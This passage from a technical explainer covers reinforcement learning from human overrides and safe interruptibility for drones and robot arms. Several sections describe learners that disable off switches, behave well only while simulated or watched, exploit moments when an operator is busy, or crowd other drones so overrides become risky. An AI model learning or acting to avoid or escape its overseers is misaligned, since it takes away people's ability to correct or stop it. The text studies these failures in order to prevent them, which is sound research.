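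The simulated experiments are consistent with this. They used artificial experts of varying skill, which usually stepped in when a separate critic rated their action clearly above the robot's. Scores were scaled so that a reference expert scored 100. With an expert that scored about 15, RLIF trained a one-legged hopping robot to a score of 108, while HG-DAgger, which imitates the expert's actions during overrides, reached 25. When the overrides came at random moments, RLIF's average score on a task with a robotic hand fell from 78 to 35. On the hopping task, however, RLIF still averaged 91 with random overrides, so good timing cannot fully explain the results there.

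A person supervised the tests on a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds, or about 20 minutes, of training. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds.

A person can also change the reward without touching the controls, as the labels in the obstacle-avoidance study by Li, Fang and colleagues did. In ordinary flight the reward at each step is

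r = r_distance + r_heading + r_height

The three terms penalise the drone for not having arrived, for pointing away from its target and for flying too far above or below it. The heading penalty is 0.4 × angle/180 and applies once the angle reaches 15 degrees. A drone that turns 60 degrees to get around the crane loses 0.13 points per step. The simulated drone received more than two commands a second, so a five-second detour costs at least 1.3 points, compared with 8 points for arriving. When the network trained on the labels recognises a situation that calls for avoidance, the reward becomes

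r = r_distance + r_detour + r_height

The detour term rewards heading for the temporary target. To place that target in the city, the system takes the directions in which the distance sensors measure more than 25 metres of free space and picks the one closest to the direction of the real target.

This helped most with DDPG, the older algorithm from which TD3 was developed. Its success rate in the simulated city rose from 73% to 92%, and its average flight, weighted for distance, fell from 264 steps to 180. In the rural and forest scenes, success rates rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. Labelling has a practical advantage over steering because people can do it from recordings, without time pressure. A label also affects every later flight with similar sensor readings. Labelling would not help with a boom that the sensors miss, because the boom would be missing from the network's input.

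### The action the operator preferred

During an override, the operator chooses one action and rejects another in the same state. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both halves of this comparison. Hug-DRL does not store the policy's proposal, but proxy value propagation needs it, so each record from an override contains both the operator's action hₜ and the proposed action pₜ. On those steps, training reduces

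(Q(sₜ, hₜ) − 1)² + (Q(sₜ, pₜ) + 1)²

At the start of the override, the operator's steering command is 0.3 (left) and the policy's is 0.5 (straight on). Training pushes the critic's Q-value for 0.3 towards +1 and its Q-value for 0.5 towards −1. These targets label the Q-values directly and replace the reward function.

A second term spreads the labels to the rest of the flight:

(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γ max Q′(sₜ₊₁, a))²

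This is the usual critic update without a reward, and it applies to all 600 records. Once the actor has learned to turn left where the operator did, the best action at step 301 is worth 1. With γ at 0.95, flying straight on at step 300 is worth 0.95, because it leads to a state from which the drone can still turn. RLIF gives the same step a penalty of −1. A drone trained with proxy value propagation will therefore tend to turn where the operator turned, while one trained with RLIF learns to stay further away, which is safer if the operator reacted late.

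An apparently simpler method is to give the operator's actions a reward of +1 and the rejected ones −1. The critic can learn only from the +1, because it needs to know the next state and the drone never flew the rejected action. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the policy learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would always be in control. In the crane example, the override would be worth 100 points, which the policy could earn by flying at the boom.

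The labels cover every step of an override, which causes a problem near the end. After four seconds the drone may be clear of the boom, and the policy's proposal to fly straight on may be sensible. If the operator is also flying straight on by then, the critic receives +1 and −1 for almost the same action. The operator can limit this by handing back control as soon as the danger has passed.

In a driving simulator, Peng and colleagues trained a car for 40,000 steps, with a person in control for 37% of them. The car then completed 86% of its drives in scenes it had not seen. The best conventional learner completed 82% after a million steps, even with a reward function to learn from. Without the spreading term, the car's success rate fell to 22%. Several of these comparisons rest on a single run, and every result comes from the best version saved during training, so only the large gaps deserve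 much weight. The method also assumes that the person acts well, and the researchers report that poor human actions damage learning.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains on corrections more often without changing the learning formulas. It has two replay buffers, one for demonstrations and one for experience collected during training. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 complete demonstrations by a person. The policy's own steps go only into the experience buffer, but corrections go into both. Each training batch takes half its records from each buffer.

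Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 records before the crane flight and the experience buffer holds 50,000. A batch of 128 would then contain two or three records from the left turn. With a single buffer of 50,000, as in the earlier example, only about one batch in four would contain any.

The critic's target is

yₜ = rₜ + γ Q′(sₜ₊₁, a′)

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. The actor maximises

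Q(s, a) + α H

where H measures how random the policy's choices are and α is an adjustable weight that keeps it exploring. The reward comes from an image classifier, which gives 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The formulas do not distinguish the operator's actions from the policy's, so nothing marks step 300 as a mistake.

Like HI-RL, HIL-SERL has no term that makes the actor imitate the operator. HI-RL's performance collapsed in Wu and colleagues' driving test once people stopped helping, but HIL-SERL did far better on real robot arms. One possible reason is that corrections make up more of each batch. Another is that HIL-SERL's policy has some randomness, so it tries actions further from its most likely one. This could help it cross a dip in the critic's estimates like the one between straight on and left.

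After an hour and a half of training with HIL-SERL, a robot arm inserted a memory card successfully in every test and took 4.8 seconds. A policy trained to imitate the same amount of human data succeeded in 29% of tests and took 8.3 seconds. Across the tasks, HIL-SERL had roughly twice the success rate of imitation and was 1.8 times as fast, which suggests that training on reward improved the policy beyond what people had shown it. However, a drone that hits a crane usually can't try again the way an arm can after dropping a memory card.

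Luo, Xu and colleagues found that policies improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore. They warn against repeatedly giving long corrections that complete the task for the robot, because these make the critic overestimate values and can destabilise training. At the crane, the operator should steer the drone around the boom and then return control rather than fly it on to the customer.

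### The flying the operator left alone

The operator did not intervene in 500 of the 600 steps. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) treats those steps as evidence that the policy was doing well enough, which requires a model of when a person intervenes.

In their model, an operator compares the action they would take with the action they expect from the drone. In simplified form, the probability of an override is

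P(override) = Φ(Q(s, h) − Q(s, p̂) − c)

Here h is the operator's own action, p̂ is the action they expect from the drone, and c is the effort of taking control. The cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the result into a probability. The full model averages over the actions the operator might take and might expect.

Suppose the operator values the left turn at 1.5, expects the drone to fly into the crane's boom, and values a collision at −1. If c is 1.5, the probability of an override is Φ(1.0), or 84%. On an open street, where the operator would fly the way they expect the drone to, the probability is Φ(−1.5), or 7%. It is also 7% if the operator wrongly expects the drone to avoid the crane. The formula uses the expected action because the operator has to decide whether to override before seeing what the drone does.

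The learner doesn't know the operator's Q-values. But the model assumes that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, and then

Q(s, h) − Q(s, p̂) = ln π(h | s) − ln π(p̂ | s)

where π(h | s) is the probability of choosing h in state s. This allows the policy being trained to stand in for the unknown Q-values. A second network represents what the operator expects, and the two train together to reduce

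J = ½ J_when + ½ J_how

At each of the 600 steps, J_when measures how badly the model predicts whether the operator steps in. J_how measures how unlikely the policy is to choose the operator's actions during the 100-step override. On steps without an override, J_when trains the policy to rate the expected action nearly as highly as the operator's own. After training, only the policy is used to fly.

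This interpretation is valid only if the operator is watching. If the operator was watching the third drone's video while the second drifted too close to a façade, the second drone's records would still count as approved flying. A version for swarms would need to record which drone the operator was looking at and leave out the other drones' records.

After ten rounds of training in simulation, MILE matched the success rate of the expert correcting it on two robot-arm tasks. But the simulated experts stepped in according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. A more convincing test used a real arm and a real person. After four rounds of three attempts each, the arm put a block through a matching hole 80% of the time, while the competing imitation methods improved little.

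Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the model of human behaviour on ten people, who were in control roughly 30% to 40% of the time. It predicted their overrides better than an ordinary neural network trained on data from earlier rounds. However, the model uses only the current state, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it can't represent a person waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

### How good are the corrections?

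*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, November 2026) examined what people do when they supervise a learning robot. Eight participants familiar with controlling robots remotely watched a simulated arm learn three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, including some 40,000 under human control. To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate reference policy and critic for each task.

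The participants stepped in when progress stalled. Just before an override, the robot's action was about as good as at other times, but the value of its situation had usually stopped rising or had begun to fall. This is evidence against MILE's model and the simulated experts in the RLIF experiments, both of which react to a single moment.

The evidence has two weaknesses. According to the protocol, participants stepped in when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making too little progress, so the finding may partly reflect their instructions. Stalled progress also predicts overrides poorly. On held-out test data, a model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the steps with an override, but only 17.5% of its positive predictions were correct. A model based on the current action did worse, at 45% and 11%.

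A stall is also a poor description of the danger at the crane, because a drone flying at full speed towards a boom makes progress until it crashes. The study is more informative about when an operator would help a drone that hovers in front of the mast.

The participants' actions were only somewhat better than the robot's. The reference critic assigned the human action a higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, and the lowest rate is barely better than chance. The robot was further from its goal after 30.1% of overrides. By the researchers' measure, a typical action during an override implied a route to the goal about three times as long as the best one. In complete demonstrations the implied route was about twice as long as the best one, so people did worse when they had to take over partway through.

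This is a serious problem for methods that copy the operator. HG-DAgger would copy an action no better than the policy's own in 30% to 48% of corrections. Proxy value propagation would also label the policy's action −1, even when it was the better one. HIL-SERL uses the reward to determine which actions were good, but it samples bad corrections as often as good ones. Hug-DRL's advantage-based weight would filter out some of the bad ones if the critic is right. RLIF doesn't depend on the quality of the operator's actions, but if people react to a stall, it penalizes the last step of the stall, and the penalty reaches the original mistake only through discounting.

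These percentages probably do not apply to a drone near a crane. The reference critic may score solutions too low when they differ from its own policy's, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the trained policies often solved a task in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Handling small objects with a simulated arm also takes precision, whereas almost any turn is better than flying into a boom. The first second of the operator's turn is therefore very likely better than what the policy proposed, but the last second, when the drone is already clear, may well not be.

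Q-OIL, the learning method that came out of the study, treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. It trains two critics with these targets:

task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b I + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The indicator I is 1 during an override and 0 otherwise, and b is a small bonus. The actor follows the optimistic critic, with a weak imitation term added. If b is 0.1, each step of the left turn gains 0.1 points, which encourages the drone to try turning left. Step 300 gains nothing, because both targets use the task critic's value for the next state, and the task critic never receives the bonus.

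With a single critic, the bonus could propagate back to earlier steps. A hundred steps at 0.1 points each add up to almost 2 points after discounting, and a drone could collect nearly all of that by flying straight at the boom. Peng and colleagues found the same problem with a reward of +1. In Q-OIL, the bonus also fades as the policy improves, because overrides make up a smaller share of the data.

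Four people supervised six methods on two simulated arm tasks, and Q-OIL performed best. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. This shows that they learn slowly from real people, but they might have succeeded with more time. Where HIL-SERL has succeeded, it took between one and two and a half hours of training. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL completed a bag-packing task in half of its 30 attempts, while the same method without the bonus never completed it. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) also tries to get more out of each correction, by shaping the critic around actions close to the human's, and was also tested on a real arm.

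### Programs that learn to override

If people step in mainly because a robot is stuck, a program might be able to do much of that work. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained one for a real robot arm. It estimates a value V, which rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion, and calculates a risk from the most recent steps:

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) Σ γᵣⁱ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

ΔV is the progress made in a step, ε is the progress expected, and γᵣ gives older steps less weight. When the risk is high enough, the program searches a memory of past overrides for the most similar failure. It then steers towards a good state that the robot reached later in that run.

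Suppose the drone is at V = 0.6, the expected progress is 0.01 per step, γᵣ is 0.9 and the sum covers ten steps. If the drone has been hovering in front of the mast, the risk is 0.026. If it is flying at the boom and gaining 0.02 per step, every shortfall is negative and the risk stays at or below zero. The program would rescue the hovering drone and let the other crash, unless its value estimate already accounted for cranes.

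Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to step in while the policy is learning. At each decision it can leave the policy in control, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a task-specific program built from simple movements. It receives a small penalty for using either kind of help. At regular intervals it has to leave the policy unassisted for a while to measure how well the policy performs alone. These periods get longer after several successes in a row and shorter after a safety failure. On one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

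| Tests on a real robot arm | Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, five tasks | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| October 2026, five partly different tasks | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Both programs saved a great deal of human effort. The evidence that they also produce better policies is weaker. UniIntervene's lead in June was seven more successes in 100 attempts, and it disappeared in the October tests. UniIntervene++ had 18 more successes in 300 attempts than the next best methods, a lead that is less likely to be due to chance.

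The 0.8% figure also excludes work that people or other software did beforehand. During training with UniIntervene++, the policy had help for 56% of steps, nearly all of it automated. That help relied on recorded demonstrations and on the task-specific program. When the researchers removed the program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. For delivery drones, an engineer would have to supply an equivalent, such as a reliable routine for flying around an obstacle. The unassisted periods would also have to happen in a simulator, since leaving a half-trained policy alone near a real crane would be too dangerous.

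Deng and colleagues say that human supervision is still important for rare or unsafe failures and for situations unlike those in training. In the *UniIntervene++* experiments, people took control mainly early on, when the immature policy could put the arm in unsafe states. An operator who steered for 0.77% of steps would be in control for about 28 seconds an hour. The operator might need those seconds at any point in the hour to avoid a boom that appeared after the morning survey, and a program that monitors for stalled progress would not warn of it.

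## Whether drones learn to avoid being overridden

When the operator steers the third drone around the crane, the detour takes extra time, which usually lowers the drone's reward. If this happens on every flight down that street while the drone is still learning, the drone may learn to prefer another street. That is welcome if the other street is safer. But a route where the operator's video link fails could bring just as much reward, and a drone that chose it would have learned to avoid the override rather than the crane.

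A reward function can penalize overrides unintentionally, with the same effect as a deliberate override penalty. The reward that Conrad and colleagues give their simulated drone includes a deduction for abrupt changes in turning rate, calculated from the executed actions. They study overrides after training, but if a designer used the same reward while an operator was correcting a drone in training, every sharp swerve by the operator would reduce the drone's reward.

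### Flying as if nobody will step in again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for fetching a box to about 0.5 points, so the robot has an incentive to stay inside and sort, even though its owner set the rewards to make it fetch boxes.

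Their first step is to change what an override looks like in the data. When a person carries the robot indoors, the robot's records describe a world in which going outside sometimes fails. If the override replaces the robot's own commands instead, the records describe a robot that drove itself indoors. For a drone, the probability of executing action a in state s is then

θ I(s) π_op(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

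Here I(s) is 1 in states where the operator calls for an override and 0 elsewhere, π_op describes how the operator flies, and π is the policy. The factor θ is the probability that the call takes effect.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its policy still approaches the best one for the original task as θ rises to 1, wherever the operator steps in and however the operator flies. After enough training, the drone should fly as if nobody will ever override it again, so it should neither avoid overrides nor seek them. The definition concerns only the long run, so a learner can meet it despite a bias that fades.

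It also assumes that the reward function is correct. A shutdown in the rain gives no information about how much a box is worth, but an operator who overrides a drone at the crane's boom has noticed a danger missing from the drone's value estimates.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning is an off-policy method and Sarsa an on-policy one. Both estimate the value of an action from the reward plus the value of what comes next, but they fill in the next action differently:

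Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate. Sarsa uses the action that the drone executes next, which during an override is the operator's.

To prove that Sarsa fails, Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states, which could be two streets. A drone in the side street can stay there for 0.9 points a step or move to the main street for 1 point. Each step in the main street also earns 1 point, unless an override sends the drone back to the side street, which earns 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.5 and no overrides, using the main street is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points, and staying in the side street is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

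If the operator turns the drone back every time, it alternates between earning 1 point and 0, and using the main street is worth only 1.33. Sarsa learns values that include the overrides, so its drone stays in the side street. Q-learning still values the main street as if the drone will take the best action there, which is to fly on. Its estimate therefore remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and its drone keeps trying the main street.

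Sarsa needs only a small fix. During an override, the learner's update should use the action the policy would have chosen next instead of the one the operator chose. Hug-DRL already computes its TD3 target this way, so it doesn't treat future overrides as part of the task.

Q-learning passes the test only if the drone keeps trying every action in every state. If the operator always turned the drone back, it would never learn what reward it would get for flying along the main street, so the proof allows some overrides to fail. One permitted schedule sets the probability that an override takes effect to θ = 1 − c/√n, where n counts visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, an override would have a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit to a state. A smaller c reduces the failures, but no failure would be acceptable over a real city, so the drone would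 have to do this part of its exploring in a simulator.

### Proposed and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to anything that changes an action after the policy selects it, such as an operator, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. They show that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it adapts to the change. Virtual Sarsa, the repaired version of Sarsa, is on-policy but does not adapt to overrides.

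They trained four algorithms on two small grid tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disables an off switch. In the other, the learner can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random.

| Algorithm | What its estimates are based on | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
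| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action the policy proposes | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (the standard kind) | The next action executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of the whole policy | Yes | No |

No algorithm handles both the off-switch task and the whisky task correctly. A learner that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores how whisky impairs its steering. On a drone, a worn motor could have a similar effect to whisky, delivering 80% thrust when the drone commands full thrust. If the log records the delivered thrust as the drone's action, a Q-learning drone will choose actions as though the motor were sound.

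Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can choose how to record each kind of change to an action. If the log records the original action, the change becomes part of the environment and the learner adapts to it. A drone's log could therefore record the executed action when an operator steps in and the proposed action when a motor underperforms.

They also distinguish two ways a learner may adapt to supervision. It may steer towards states where the supervisor has less control, for example by disabling the switch, or it may change its behaviour at the moment of supervision so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene.

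A third task tested the second kind. A supervisor simulated the learner's policy before letting it do a real job, and aborted the job if the simulated policy exploited a flaw in the reward function. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real job. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behavior arguably preferable, despite the lower reward, because it exposes the flaw. An engineer who approves a swarm's policy based on simulated flights would also want its faults to show up in the simulation.

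### Tests with neural networks

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to lookup tables, which store a separate number for every state and action. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two small neural networks on an earlier version of the off-switch task. The learner earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every step. The short route crossed a square where the learner had a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place for the rest of the episode. A detour led to a button that disabled the interruption.

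A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, did not, but only because the researchers had changed their program to train on the executed action instead of the proposed one. A swarm's flight log would need the same care, since recording the proposed action in place of the executed one could reverse the result.

Leike and colleagues also made Rainbow look only one step ahead before using its own value estimate. When it summed the rewards of three executed steps in the whisky task, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Avoiding whisky is sensible, but the result shows that changed actions affect the value estimates when rewards are summed over several steps. Many deep learners use such sums to speed up training, so overrides would probably affect their estimates in the same way.

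*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) reports a result that seems to contradict the theory: a learner using ordinary Q-learning with a table learned to disable the button. The learner earned 10 points for each step on a task square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere, while a simulated person occasionally pressed the button and moved the learner away. After learning to disable the button first, it earned 9,945 points per trial, close to the maximum of 9,967. This is probably because the forced moves were not recorded as the learner's own actions, so Q-learning treated them as part of the environment, which it does adapt to.

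Riedl and Harrison considered giving the learner extra reward to make up for what it loses during an override, but the right amount is hard to calculate. The learner still has a reason to disable the override button if the amount is too small, and too large an amount would make overrides attractive, as Peng and colleagues found.

Their own remedy is to switch the learner to a simulation during the override, where it continues its task and collects reward while a person moves the real machine. A frozen copy of the policy then returns the machine to its task before learning resumes in the real world. With this arrangement, the learner did not disable the button. In a slightly different layout without the return phase, it disabled the button every time because it lost reward on the way back to the task. A drone has the same problem when returning from a detour.

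### From one learner to a swarm

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows how overrides of one machine can mislead another. In its example, two self-driving cars share a road too narrow for overtaking. Each earns reward for arriving quickly and loses reward for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never does.

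Adam does not brake when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore travel faster by following too closely, despite the small penalty. Once the car has learned this, Adam no longer dares to brake, even on snow, although his brake pedal still works.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building override mechanisms outside an AI agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot tamper with them. This is sound advice for a drone's radio link and control switch, but drones in a swarm might learn to avoid being overridden without tampering with either. For example, they might learn to fly so close to the drone an operator usually stops that stopping it would risk a collision.

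The single-learner definition doesn't carry over to swarms, because which policy is best for one drone depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two conditions. The drones must still be able to try every action in every state as θ rises to 1. And each update must be independent of θ, given the current estimates, state and action:

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

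For a joint-action learner, aₜ is the combined action of the whole swarm. Given that action, the reward and next state do not depend on who chose each part. Joint-action learners therefore meet the second condition if they use an update rule such as Q-learning. For an independent learner, aₜ is only the drone's own action, and the outcome also depends on whether an operator has just overridden another drone.

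The proof uses a game in which two players each choose between two actions, and both earn 1 point if they choose the same one. The players could be two drones that meet head-on in a narrow street. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely. If one keeps left and the other right, they block each other and earn nothing.

Suppose drone B's policy prefers left but picks at random 20% of the time, so B goes left in 90% of meetings. Drone A learns that left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 0.1. An operator then overrides B in half of the meetings and sends it right. B now goes left in only 45% of meetings, so left is worth 0.45 to A and right is worth 0.55, and A switches to right. When the operator stops overriding B, B again goes left in 90% of meetings, and the two drones block each other.

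El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof uses a case in which B already prefers right. If ε is the share of choices made at random, A's chance of a reward for going left is (ε/2)(1 − θ), which depends on θ.

A joint-action learner has four estimates, one for each combination. "Both left" is worth 1 and "A left, B right" is worth 0, however often the operator steps in. Overrides may still influence which of the two safe combinations the drones settle on, since the learner gets more data on some combinations than on others, but they do not distort the value of either. The drawback, as before, is that a larger swarm has many more combinations.

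### The cost of discarding overridden steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix independent learning by telling every drone when any drone in the swarm is being overridden, so that they all discard that step from their training data. In the example, A keeps only the meetings at which B acted on its own policy, so the value of left returns to 0.9.

This becomes expensive as the swarm grows. If overrides are independent and each of m drones is under override on a share p of steps, the share of steps that remain is

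(1 − p)ᵐ

If operators override each of four drones on 2% of steps, independently, and any step with an override is discarded, 92% of steps remain. With 50 drones, about 36% remain (0.98⁵⁰). More data is lost early in training, because people step in more often. In the driving experiment by Peng and colleagues, a person was in control for 37% of steps. At that rate, four drones would keep 16% of their data.

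The share of steps free of overrides may be even lower than 36%. With 50 independent drones, two or more would be under override at the same time on about a quarter of steps, which would require several operators or a safeguard. If a single operator steered one drone at a time, overriding each of the 50 drones on 2% of steps would leave no step free of overrides. If every override were a group command to all 50 drones, however, 98% of the data would remain.

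The proof also requires a lot of exploration. In one of its schedules, the share of random actions in a state is a constant c divided by the m-th root of the number of visits to that state, where m is the number of drones. With 50 drones and c at 1, each drone would choose at random 76% of the time after a million visits. A smaller c lowers this share, but the share still hardly falls with experience. El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that the schedule guards against an operator who tries to override every drone at every step, and that practical systems could use a faster one.

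Discarding data can also introduce bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two routes. Without discounting, the first route is worth 1/2 and the second 1/3, but an override always occurs when the second goes badly. If the learner deletes every episode with an override, only the good runs of the second route remain, and its estimated value rises to 2/3. The learner then chooses the worse route and needs more overrides than before.

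El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by deleting single steps and by assuming that an override depends on the state and the actions, not on how the step turns out. An operator at the crane could break that assumption. If the drone's sensors miss the boom, their readings are the same whether or not it is there, but the operator steps in only when it is. Deleting the overridden steps leaves only the records of clear streets, so flying straight on keeps its high value.

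The theory excludes this case because it assumes that every drone observes the complete state. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Aslund, 2018) drops the assumption of perfect perception and considers an adversary who disturbs what a learner perceives. In that setting, the probability of reaching the best policy trades off against the probability of escaping a danger the adversary has created. Conrad and colleagues have since extended Langlois and Everitt's model to incomplete information, but only for a single drone.

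Whether the proofs for lookup tables extend to neural networks also remains an open question for swarms. Training a network on one state changes its output in similar states, while changing one table entry doesn't affect the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues left networks to future work and warned that a network might overfit to the states that overrides push the drones into. A critic that receives every drone's executed action during training resembles a joint-action learner, so it may be less vulnerable than separate critics. This is inferred from the proofs for tables, and it would not hold if the critic mistakenly received the proposed actions instead.

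### What an override penalty teaches

Much research on safe learning penalises the learner for overrides rather than ignoring them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared safeguards in simulations of a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor. Training went better when the learner lost reward each time the safeguard had to act.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) treats an override as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. A backup policy takes the real machine to safety, but the learner gets no reward for anything after the override. In simulated robot tasks, this method led to far fewer unsafe runs during training than standard methods. The final policy could also operate without overrides.

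They also calculate what the penalty can cost. The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where P is the probability that the best policy would itself trigger an override, and ε measures how far training stopped short of its own optimum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), and the first term is at most 2P of that. If an overcautious operator would stop even a perfect drone on 10% of flights, the penalty could cost up to 20% of the maximum return.

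These safeguards apply a fixed rule, so a drone generally avoids overrides by avoiding what the rule forbids. A human operator is less consistent. Suppose the operator overrides 90% of risky passes when watching the drone, but only 10% when busy with another one. If each override deducts 1 point, the drone loses an average of 0.9 points per risky pass in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A drone that could tell when the operator was busy would lose 0.8 fewer points per pass by waiting until then. RLIF, which uses the override as its only negative reward, would have the same problem.

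The cue can be as simple as a neighbour suddenly swerving, which shows that the operator is occupied. Leike and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem in a task where a shortcut carried a penalty only if a supervisor was present, and the learner could observe whether one was. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow's insensitivity to changed actions didn't prevent this, because the supervisor changed the reward, as an override penalty does, and not the action.

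### Learning from corrections without avoiding overrides

An engineer who trains a drone on corrections wants overrides to change how it flies, but safe interruptibility requires the learned values to be the same with or without overrides. The two aims also conflict over which records to sample from the replay buffer. HIL-SERL samples corrections more often than other records, while El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest favouring steps that come long after the last override.

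Safe interruptibility, as Orseau and Armstrong define it, rules out only some kinds of learning from overrides. Q-learning can use the operator's left turn as evidence of what a left turn leads to and still be safely interruptible. The definition excludes a drone that values a street less because an operator tends to step in there. An imitation term does change the policy because of an override, but in Hug-DRL its weight fades with training, so the critic eventually determines the policy. This fits the definition as worded, but a critic that has never learned about the boom could eventually lead the drone back towards it.

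No experiment described here has compared ways of combining the two aims in a swarm, so they can be judged only by reasoning. The most promising way is to penalise the danger rather than the override. After the first incident, an engineer could add the boom to the map and have a program search the flight logs for every drone that was on course to hit it, including those that nobody overrode.

| What the drone does | Override penalty | Danger penalty |
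|---|---|---|
| Turns early | 0 | 0 |
| Flies at the boom until the operator steps in | −1 | −1 |
| Flies at the boom unobserved and narrowly misses | 0 | −1 |

With the danger penalty, the drone gains nothing by escaping the operator's attention. The reward depends only on the state and the action, as the proofs require. However, somebody has to define the danger, and operators are most useful for dangers that nobody has defined yet. The drone also needs some input that reveals the boom, or the penalty will appear random. Li, Fang and colleagues came close to this approach with their human labels but did not examine whether the drone learned to avoid supervision.

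Simulated continuation, which Riedl and Harrison designed to hide the override from the learner, could supply the same information. If the simulation included the crane's boom, the simulated drone would fly on and hit it while the operator steered the real drone to safety. The critic would then record a loss caused by the crane and none caused by the operator. This requires a model of the street that is accurate and up to date within moments of the override. For most cities, running the simulation afterwards from the log would be more realistic.

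Telling drones when an operator has overridden a neighbour might preserve more data than El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy does. If a drone's next observation and reward depend only on itself and its two nearest neighbours, it could discard only the steps on which any of those three was overridden. If each drone were overridden on 2% of steps, it would keep 94% of its data, whatever the size of the swarm. But overrides can also affect a drone indirectly, since a neighbour may be out of position after dodging an overridden drone outside the group of three.

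Another option is to keep every step and give the policy the override signal as an input. In the passing game, drone A would learn that left is worth 0.9 when B is flying itself and nothing when the operator is sending B right. But because the learner also estimates the value of future states, the drone can learn which of its actions lead to an override and start to avoid or seek one. The learner could prevent this by always setting the signal to "no override" when it estimates the value of the next state. The signal would still tell the drone when the operator is busy, as the supervisor's presence did in the shortcut task.

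The designer could also train the actor to imitate corrections, such as the left turn, but exclude them from the critic's value estimates. For a single off-policy drone, this discards more data than the theory requires, because the executed turn is valid evidence of what that turn leads to. It also undermines Hug-DRL's filter, which relies on the critic. Excluding corrections makes more sense for independent learners, whose value estimates become less accurate when an operator steers a neighbouring drone.

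*Parenting* (2019) avoids the conflict by removing the ordinary reward. The learner based its behaviour on a person's preferences between recorded clips, and the person would never prefer a clip in which the learner escaped an interruption. After 50 comparisons in a version of the off-switch task, its preferred policy did not press the button in any of 100 trials. But a person can fully judge behaviour on a grid of a few squares, whereas in clips of a drone over a city, an evasive detour might look like an ordinary choice of route.

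Researchers could test which of these arrangements works in a simulated city where the operator has a blind spot. They could train the same swarm under each arrangement and count how many flights move into the blind spot once the overrides begin.

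## What happens when control returns to the learned policy

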